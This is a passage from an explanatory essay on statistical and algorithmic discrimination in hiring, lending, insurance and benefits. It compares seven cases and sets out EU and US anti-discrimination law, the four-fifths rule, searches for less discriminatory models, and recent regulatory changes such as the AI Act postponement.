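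Eidelson worries instead that concern for the worse off has no particular connection to sex or race. It applies just as much to an employer who requires a degree, since people without one are often poor. It might even justify letting an employer hire as cheaply as possible and give the savings to people too badly off to be candidates at all. Few employers would do that, but preventing discrimination and helping the poorest are still different aims.

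Leniency does not always reduce harm either. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages. If many of them then default and lose their homes, they may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Judging harm in lending therefore requires data on who gets a loan and what happens to them afterwards.

### Small disadvantages that add up

In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan look beyond any single decision to explain the wrong. They describe three levels of unfair treatment: one manager may be prejudiced, a whole profession may be closed to women, or a trait such as race may limit people's access to education, work, credit and housing at once. They consider discrimination especially concerning when the disadvantage is systematic in this way, and most of all when it passes from parents to children.

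Small disadvantages at successive stages of hiring can compound into a large one. Suppose a woman is 20% less likely than an equally good man to see a job advert. If she applies, the employer's software is 20% less likely to select her, and the manager is then 20% less likely to offer her the job. Her chance of getting the job is about 51% of his (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each step just meets the four-fifths standard in American hiring guidelines.

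Eidelson similarly argues that inequality along visible lines such as race or gender, which he calls "patterned inequality", does damage that equally large but random inequality would not. It makes stereotypes useful to employers, and people who expect rejection have less reason to train, as in Coate and Loury's model. In racially segregated places, one person's bad luck also affects neighbours and relatives who have the same disadvantages. Accurate prediction tends to preserve the pattern, since people who have had fewer opportunities will, on average, look like worse prospects. Their future successes are also harder to predict, so a program that picks the safest candidates will choose even fewer of them than one that knew who would do best.

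In this objection, Eidelson's reason for changing the decision is its effect on society, regardless of how the inequality arose or whether an employer has wronged a particular applicant.

Software could also systematically disadvantage unnamed groups. Sahlgren suggests that arbitrary groups, those not defined by a trait like gender, may have no moral complaint of discrimination. That seems right for one employer. But suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of able applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than 1% of able applicants are rejected by all three. If all three use the same model in the same way, 20% are. People with an unusual combination of job titles could then be in the same position as left-handed people in a society where no employer would hire them.

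An employer or lender might reply that it is responsible only for its own decisions. This reply has some merit, because the account does not identify which of many decisions should change. It is weaker for Meta or Workday, because many companies use their software in hiring.

### Did Svea wrong the man it refused?

The man in Finland was refused a loan partly because men default more often. As far as anyone knows, he had suffered no earlier injustice as a man, and the refusal did not mark men as inferior. Finnish men do not face the same obstacle across many areas of life. If statistical discrimination were wrong only when it compounded injustice, insulted people or added to systematic disadvantage, he would have little basis for a complaint against Svea.

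He still has a good complaint, because the company decided without considering evidence about him that it had or could easily have obtained. A woman in his position would have the same complaint. His case is therefore a problem for definitions that mention only unprivileged groups, such as IBM's. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which the philosophy podcast Elucidations discusses, is broader. It covers imposing a relative disadvantage on people because they belong to a salient social group, and men are such a group.

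Young men who pay more for car insurance have a weaker complaint. The insurer has little other information about their risk, they can lower the price by driving safely for some years, and the surcharge rarely comes with disadvantages in other areas. Their best argument is about harm, because a young man on a low wage who needs a car for work may struggle to pay, and his careful driving earns him no discount at first. This is a reason to offer him a cheap way to prove himself, perhaps a device that records how he drives, if he accepts the monitoring.

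IBM's formulation thus describes reasonably well the wrongs that keep a group at a disadvantage. It leaves out the wrongs a company can do to a single customer from any group. Someone who used it as a checklist would look for harm to women and miss Svea's treatment of men.

### Age, and whether everyone gets a turn

Age differs from sex and nationality because people normally pass through every age. Suppose an insurer charges men €100 a year more than women. Over 50 years of driving, a man pays €5,000 more. If the insurer instead charges everyone under 26 an extra €500 a year, each driver who starts at 18 pays €4,000 more in total. The age rule costs more per year but does not leave one group of people worse off over a lifetime. For the same reason, it is easy to accept that a state will not let 15-year-olds drive.

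This is a good defence of many age rules, but only if people actually get their turn at being favoured. A job seeker of 58 who loses access to a training course may never get another chance. The Austrian service had not favoured this person at 35 either, because its software did not exist then. Younger people could have been favoured first and disadvantaged later, but the first older people under the new system would only have been disadvantaged. An immigrant who arrives at 50 also misses the favourable years.

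A 30-year-old can use new skills for 35 years and a 60-year-old for perhaps five, so a defender of the plan could fairly argue that younger people benefit for longer. But the model put everyone aged 50 and over in the same band, including people with 15 years of work ahead of them. People in the low group also did not generally gain less from the service's programmes.

Some bad decisions also have lasting effects. A long spell out of work at 55 can reduce a person's pension for life, and one at 20 can delay a whole career. The fact that people pass through the same ages does not even out these losses if some suffer more than others. Age can also combine with sex, as in Hellman's example of the company that avoids women between 20 and 40. Men of that age never face the rule, so it still disadvantages women relative to men, even though women eventually age out of it.

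The argument from taking turns does not excuse errors either. The fraud model flags older people less accurately, and those flags are no better founded just because a younger British claimant will probably be 60 one day.

### Gender beyond recorded sex

Most of the systems in the seven cases either used a record of sex with two values or used no record of sex. Neither approach works well for people whose gender differs from their recorded sex or is not in any record.

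The first problem is that predictions may be inaccurate for nonbinary and trans people. If 50 of 10,000 training records belong to nonbinary people and half of those people found work, chance alone gives that 50% rate a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Developers usually merge such a small group with another, so the model applies patterns that hold for most men or most women to people they may not fit. If an office has recorded a trans woman as male, the model gives her the average for men, though employers may treat her differently from men and from other women.

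Eidelson's requirement also applies here. Few trans people would describe their gender as a choice, but they make some of the most personal choices anyone makes about how to live with it, including what name and documents to use. A system that overrides those choices with an old entry ignores relevant evidence that is often easy to obtain. It can also demean people by implying that the authority does not accept who they are.

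Compounding can happen even when the data has no entry for gender. Someone who left a job because of harassment may have a gap in their work history that lowers their score. If a lender fails to connect a person's old and new names, years of repaid loans can disappear from their file.

Common repairs do not help much. With equalized-odds postprocessing, someone has to decide whether the men's or the women's threshold applies to a person who is neither. Audits cannot find a difference between groups that the records do not distinguish. Recording gender in more detail would let audits test for such differences, but it would also create a list of people whom others might want to harm. A voluntary survey, kept separate from the decision, would be safer than another compulsory field on the form. Even then, there might be too few respondents in some groups to detect any but large differences, and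 a careful study of individual complaints could reveal more.

### The seven cases compared

The table applies six questions to the cases. Some entries are judgments on incomplete evidence.

| Case | Is the generalisation true? | Does the label record past unfairness? | Who bears the errors? | Does the decision help or punish? | Can the person correct it? | Do the disadvantages recur elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
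| Austrian job-seeker scores | Broadly; exaggerated for young women in Vienna | Partly, through employers' choices | People who needed help and would not have got it | Rations help | Through an adviser | Yes, for older people and foreigners seeking work |
| Car insurance | Often for sex among the young; unproven for birthplace | Mostly not | Careful drivers in expensive groups | Sets a price | Over time, with a good record, but not the birthplace surcharge | Rarely for young men; often for immigrants |
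| Credit scoring | For sex, yes; unproven for Svea's use of place of residence | Sometimes, through earlier lending | Reliable borrowers | Withholds a loan | Only if the lender considers their own finances | Not much for the man in Finland; more for women with short credit records |
| Hiring software | Unknown for Workday | Often, if the label is "hired" | Able applicants | Withholds an opportunity | Rarely | Possibly, at many employers |
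| Job adverts | Perhaps on average; delivery magnifies it | Possibly, through habits and stereotypes | Interested people who never see the advert | Withholds an opportunity | Hardly, as they do not know | Yes, within the same occupations |
| British benefit advances | Weaker for older people; unknown for nationality | Possibly, if caseworkers misjudge requests | Honest older and foreign claimants | Delays money and demands proof | Usually, with documents | Yes, for many foreigners |
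| Visa and childcare checks | Unknown for visas; apparently true of Dutch applications for a time | Yes for visas, if refusals fed the list; possibly for childcare | Honest foreigners | Leads to closer checks, and sometimes to refusal or ruinous debt | With difficulty | Yes |

In all seven cases, an organisation made decisions about individuals partly from other people's records, and the people affected by the errors had little access to the figures they needed to object. Austria published some of its model, but job seekers still could not tell whether a course would have helped them.

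The labels, meaning the outcomes the software is trained to predict, differ more from case to case. Insurers and lenders predict claims and defaults, which are close to what they care about. Their generalisations are therefore the most likely to be true, and objections to them depend most on respect, harm or earlier injustice. Recruiters, caseworkers and visa officers often create the labels through their own decisions, so someone needs to check those labels before debating whether accurate sorting is fair.

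The consequences also vary in ways that cannot be seen from the scores. In Austria, a young woman with a low score could get more help, while in the Netherlands, parents with high risk scores were investigated.

The table shows foreigners at a disadvantage in insurance, benefits and border control, but these cases took place in different countries and mostly affected different people. To find out how often the same person faces several of these disadvantages, researchers would have to follow individuals through many decisions in one country, which none of the audits did.

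## How the law separates permitted from forbidden sorting

Courts in Europe and the United States first ask whether the organisation treated the person worse because of a protected characteristic. If it didn't, they ask whether it applied a neutral rule that disadvantages people with that characteristic and, if so, whether it can justify the rule. They don't have to decide whether the decision demeaned someone or compounded an injustice. Accurate statistics can be a good defence at the second step, but rarely at the first.

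### Worse treatment because of the trait

In EU law, direct discrimination is treatment "on grounds of" a protected characteristic. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, explains that an employer can usually defend it only by showing a genuine occupational requirement, such as a theatre's need for a woman to play a female role. An employer cannot justify treating women worse by showing that they leave jobs sooner on average. The Manhart and Test-Achats rulings rejected the same kind of defence for pensions and insurance.

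Good intentions do not excuse direct discrimination. In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was direct sex discrimination because the man would have swum free if he had been a woman.

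Disparate treatment under American law requires intent, but not hostility. An employer who puts sex into a formula intends to treat people differently by sex, whatever the reason. Intent is therefore easy to judge for the Austrian job-seeker model, which openly used sex, and much harder to judge for a model that doesn't take sex as an input.

### Where a learned proxy falls

Most lawyers assess blind models under the rules on indirect discrimination, because the models' own rules don't mention a protected characteristic. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that this approach is too narrow and that some common forms of algorithmic bias might be direct discrimination. The classification matters because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination, but usually not direct discrimination.

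The swimming pool case supports them, because the council's rule mentioned only pension age, but among people aged 60 to 64 that separated women from men exactly. A proxy can also amount to direct discrimination without affecting every woman. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason. The same reasoning arguably covers the penalty that Amazon's recruiting tool gave graduates of two all-women's colleges. It would not cover the earlier example of part-time work, because the blind model also turned away 50 men.

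Many learned proxies fall between these two. A model might combine job titles, hobbies and career breaks to effectively guess each applicant's sex, and be right 95% of the time. British courts have looked for an exact match between the input and the characteristic, so this model would probably discriminate only indirectly. The company would then face a more lenient rule because its model is sometimes wrong, which is an odd reason for leniency.

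*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests. A model meets the "proxy capacity" test if something in it can stand in for the protected characteristic, and the "proxy use" test if it relies on that stand-in to reach its decision. A hiring model that receives the name of each applicant's college but gives it no weight would meet the first test but not the second. Applying the second test requires access to the model, because comparing matched profiles cannot reveal proxies.

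Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue instead that direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker regards the protected characteristic as a factor in favour of treating someone badly. An employer who uses first names to keep women out therefore discriminates directly, even though the rule looks neutral. But a developer who lets software choose among hundreds of inputs may not regard sex as a reason for anything, so using a proxy the software found by itself would seem to be indirect discrimination, however closely it matched sex. This fits ordinary ideas about blame, but it is hard to reconcile with the swimming pool case, where nobody on the council counted being a man against anyone.

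### When a neutral rule needs a justification

Under the second question, EU law first requires the claimant to show that the algorithm puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Kelly-Lyth explains that the employer must then show that the algorithm is a suitable and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. Saving money is unlikely to be a sufficient aim by itself. "Necessary" means that the employer has chosen the least discriminatory option available and struck an acceptable balance between its interests and the worker's. An employer that could reasonably obtain an equally accurate but less biased system should use it.

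The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects accurate classifiers to pass this test easily, because human judgment will seldom predict as well. Kelly-Lyth responds with a hypothetical hiring model that favours applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. People with high scores later earn good appraisals and quick promotions, but those appraisals and promotions may be biased if managers favour men. She argues that courts could require the employer to explain why slow speech matters for the job.

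This answer is strong for hiring, where label bias is a serious risk, but weaker for lending, because a lender's prejudice can't easily make a borrower miss a payment.

A tool may be biased but less so than the people it replaces. Suppose managers select 30% of men and 15% of women, and the software that replaces them selects 30% of men and 20% of women. The employer can truthfully say that the software has helped women, but another model might help them more.

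American law developed from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required applicants to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with success in the job, and both excluded Black applicants more often. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps:

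1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

In Europe the employer has to show that no other option would have discriminated less, whereas in the United States the plaintiff has to find one that would have. Finding one is much harder when the employer or its supplier holds the model and all the data.

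### How the rules differ by trait

Both questions depend on which trait is involved and what the organisation does.

| Trait | EU law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Rarely allowed as a reason for worse treatment at work; banned from insurance prices and lending decisions | Banned as a reason in employment and credit; car insurance left to the states |
| Age | Employers may justify using it; no general ban in insurance and credit | Protects workers from 40; allowed in some credit scores |
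| Nationality | Outside the race directive; separate protection for EU citizens | Not the same as national origin; some protection in hiring |

The EU's employment directive lets a state or employer justify even direct age discrimination if it serves a legitimate aim, such as labour market policy, and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive applies only to work and training, so the Finnish tribunal relied on national law when it criticised Svea's use of age.

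The EU's race directive expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The EU treaties separately protect citizens of other member states, but that protection doesn't cover a Ghanaian in Italy. A claim based on birthplace may also fail. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia. The European Court of Justice found no discrimination by ethnic origin, since a country of birth alone doesn't establish someone's ethnicity. Drivers who pay the Italian surcharge for birthplace may therefore need to rely on Italian law.

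*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* lists separate federal statutes for employment, housing, education and credit, each with its own set of protected traits. The federal law on age discrimination in employment covers people aged 40 or over and lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, so a 38-year-old applicant whom software marks down for being too young has no claim under it. Lenders may use age in a statistically sound credit score but may not count it against applicants aged 62 or over.

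The rules for indirect age discrimination are also looser. An American employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff cannot win just by finding a better alternative. This matters for Mobley's lawsuit against Workday because its collective action concerns age.

The leading American case on nationality is *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973). A clothing manufacturer in Texas refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living there lawfully, because it employed only US citizens. Nearly all the workers at its San Antonio plant were of Mexican descent. The Supreme Court held that Title VII's ban on discrimination by national origin does not cover citizenship. It added that a citizenship rule would be unlawful if it had the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A 1986 immigration law has since banned some citizenship discrimination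 in hiring, but it does not protect every foreigner who is allowed to work.

These laws do not usually require the victim to belong to a disadvantaged group, so they also cover men like the Finnish applicant. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that majority-group plaintiffs face no additional burden when they claim disparate treatment under Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks the same applies to disparate impact.

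### The rules applied to two earlier cases

The Austrian model deducted points from non-EU women aged 50 or over for three protected traits, and a court applying the EU directives would judge the three deductions differently.

The deduction for being a woman is direct sex discrimination if it leads to worse treatment, and the employment service could not defend it by showing that its data were accurate. A woman who challenged the deduction would first have to show worse treatment. She would have that complaint if it moved her into the low group, but not if it moved her from the high group to the medium group, where more support was available.

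The larger deduction for her age is easier to defend, because labour market policy can be a legitimate aim, but the service would still have to show that the rule was suitable. Eppel and colleagues found that the low group, which includes many older people, gained at least as much from most programmes, and this would count against the rule. The deduction for her citizenship falls outside the race directive unless she can show that it disadvantaged people of her ethnic origin.

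The British model for benefit advances raises both questions. It uses age, so the first question applies, but British law lets an organisation justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the department would struggle to show that it is proportionate to flag people aged 55 to 65 much more often, and less accurately, than people aged 35 to 44.

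If the model leaves out nationality, as the department says, the complaint about foreigners is one of indirect race discrimination, because the Equality Act includes nationality in race. The model flags foreigners more than twice as often, which is probably enough to show a disadvantage. The department could point to nearly equal hit rates and a typical delay of one day. A claimant could reply that the model saves little money and that the department has not shown whether other inputs would catch as much fraud with fewer checks on honest foreigners. Without that comparison, a court could reasonably decide for either side.

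### The four-fifths rule

Since 1978, American agencies have used a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to spot possible disparate impact. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treat a result below four-fifths as a warning. If an employer's software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 20%:

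20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

The software would have to select 24% of the women to reach a ratio of 0.8. A lower ratio does not by itself make the software unlawful, because the employer can still justify using it.

The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. If the software selects 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is also 0.67, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. With 100 of each, a gap at least as large as that between 30% and 20% would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if the software favoured neither sex. With 1,000 of each, chance is a very unlikely explanation for such a gap.

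The result also depends on which outcome one counts. At the assumed rates, the British fraud model flags 2% of UK nationals and 4.5% of non-UK nationals, leaving 98% and 95.5% unflagged. The ratio of those last two shares is 0.97, which easily passes the test. The rule suits decisions that select a few people for something good. The guidelines apply it to sex, race and ethnic group in employment, but not to age.

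### Equally accurate models that select different people

A developer can often build several models that are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. In one example, 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women could do a job well. The first model gives a lot of weight to unbroken employment, and the second gives a lot of weight to a work sample.

| | First model, men | First model, women | Second model, men | Second model, women |
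|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 | 200 | 260 | 240 |
| Selected and able | 210 | 140 | 182 | 168 |
| Able but not selected | 90 | 160 | 118 | 132 |

Both models select 500 people, of whom 350 are able, and miss 250 able people. Both classify 80% of the 2,000 applicants correctly. But the ratio of selection rates is 0.67 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. If the work sample costs no more, the second model is the kind of less discriminatory alternative that the law refers to. However, it selects 28 fewer able men than the first.

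In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun present a method that either finds a linear model that discriminates less and still meets the lender's performance limits, or proves that none exists. Even if none exists, there may still be a better model of another type or with other inputs. Using the method on consumer finance data, they found that ordinary models can discriminate unnecessarily.

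In *Testing the Fairness-Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), Eric Auerbach and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether an algorithm could be made fairer without losing accuracy. They applied the test to an American healthcare algorithm and found that this was possible.

*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, sets out the limits of such searches, one of which is mathematical. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job that 300 of the men and 200 of the women could do. A perfect model would select exactly those 500 people, and the women's selection rate would be 0.67 times the men's. Equal selection rates would require at least 100 mistakes, so a model that achieved them could be right about at most 95% of the applicants. This limit matters less for less accurate models, because a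 model with 80% accuracy already makes 400 mistakes, and another model with the same accuracy could make many of its mistakes about different people.

Another limit is that a model can look less discriminatory by chance. Suppose a firm builds 100 models that would all select 30% of men and 20% of women in the long run. In a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the measured gap typically varies by about two points through chance. If these variations were unrelated across models, the best-looking model would show a gap of about five points, and the firm might adopt it as an improvement. On new applicants, the gap would return to about ten points. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall call selecting models for such flattering results "d-hacking", whether or not it is deliberate. Testing the chosen model on fresh records is a simple safeguard.

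Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But a company can improve on its present model without finding the best one, and they found methods that worked well and needed little computation. They warn that reducing a disparity can leave the disadvantaged group worse off. For example, a lender that approves 30% of men and 20% of women could make the same profit by approving 15% of each at higher interest rates, which would remove the disparity but give loans to fewer women.

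In American hiring, the search also has to avoid disparate treatment. The 1991 amendments forbid employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, which probably rules out equalized-odds postprocessing. The second model in the example avoids that problem because it applies one rule and one threshold to everyone.

It is disputed whether an employer may choose a model *because* it selects more women. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, saying that even neutral measures are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. But in *Ricci* the firefighters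 had already taken the exam, and the decision allows an employer to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. A developer who compares models before anyone applies is closer to designing an exam than to discarding its results.

### American enforcement since April 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It declares a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critical account, it also pushed them to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift earlier orders based on disparate impact.

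The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, decided to close complaints that alleged only disparate impact. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*, the agency aimed to finish by 30 September 2025 and leave the complainants to sue for themselves.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the agency's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to expose likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and any alternative practice the plaintiff proposed would have to be just as effective, including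 in cost.

New Haven's decision shows that the worry about quotas is reasonable. But this reading would remove most of the second legal question for software. A model that accurately predicts biased managers' decisions could pass as a rational way to choose staff, because it can reproduce their bias without anyone intending it to.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, as DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* notes. Seyfarth Shaw sees an opening for private suits over hiring technology but is not certain that plaintiffs' lawyers will fill the gap left by the EEOC.

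The four-fifths rule may lose its official status too. In its regulatory agenda, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw its interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that employers would remain liable but lose the accepted method for proving that a test is job-related. The agency also proposed to end the annual EEO-1 reports on employees' sex and race, which would leave less data for finding disparities.

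The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the change. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that it reverses 50 years of consistent authority. If the rule stands, a woman refused credit by a model that does not use sex would find it much harder to challenge the model's effect on women under federal law. Lenders are still banned from openly using sex in credit decisions.

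States and cities have kept or added their own rules. New York City's Human Rights Law recognises disparate impact, and an Illinois law on biased AI in employment took effect in January 2026. A company that hires nationwide therefore still has reason to test its software.

### The EU's AI Act and the German reform

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it calls high-risk. These include software for hiring and credit scoring (HaystackID, *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*), as well as for targeting job adverts, deciding on public benefits and examining visa applications. The list also covers life and health insurance but not car insurance. Their developers must examine the data for possible biases and try to correct them, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it.

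None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

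The GDPR generally forbids processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Omnibus amendments widened this permission, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so a European lender did not need this permission to check how its model treats women, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR. The new rule matters more for cases like the Dutch childcare benefit model, where an auditor would want to know whether nationality was a proxy for ethnic origin.

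Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticise the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. One of their examples is a Black courier whose delivery company locked him out of his work account because its identity check did not recognise his face. They attribute such failures to the small number of people from marginalised groups in the data.

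Despite this omission, the existing act covers software because it bans direct and indirect discrimination at work whatever tool an employer uses. Kelly-Lyth argues that European equality law already covers most algorithmic bias, and that legislators should strengthen it instead of replacing it. She considers the main obstacle to be that outsiders cannot see how the systems work, so she proposes mandatory impact assessments. A German reform could similarly require employers to publish the rates at which their software selects men and women, which a rejected applicant cannot calculate alone.
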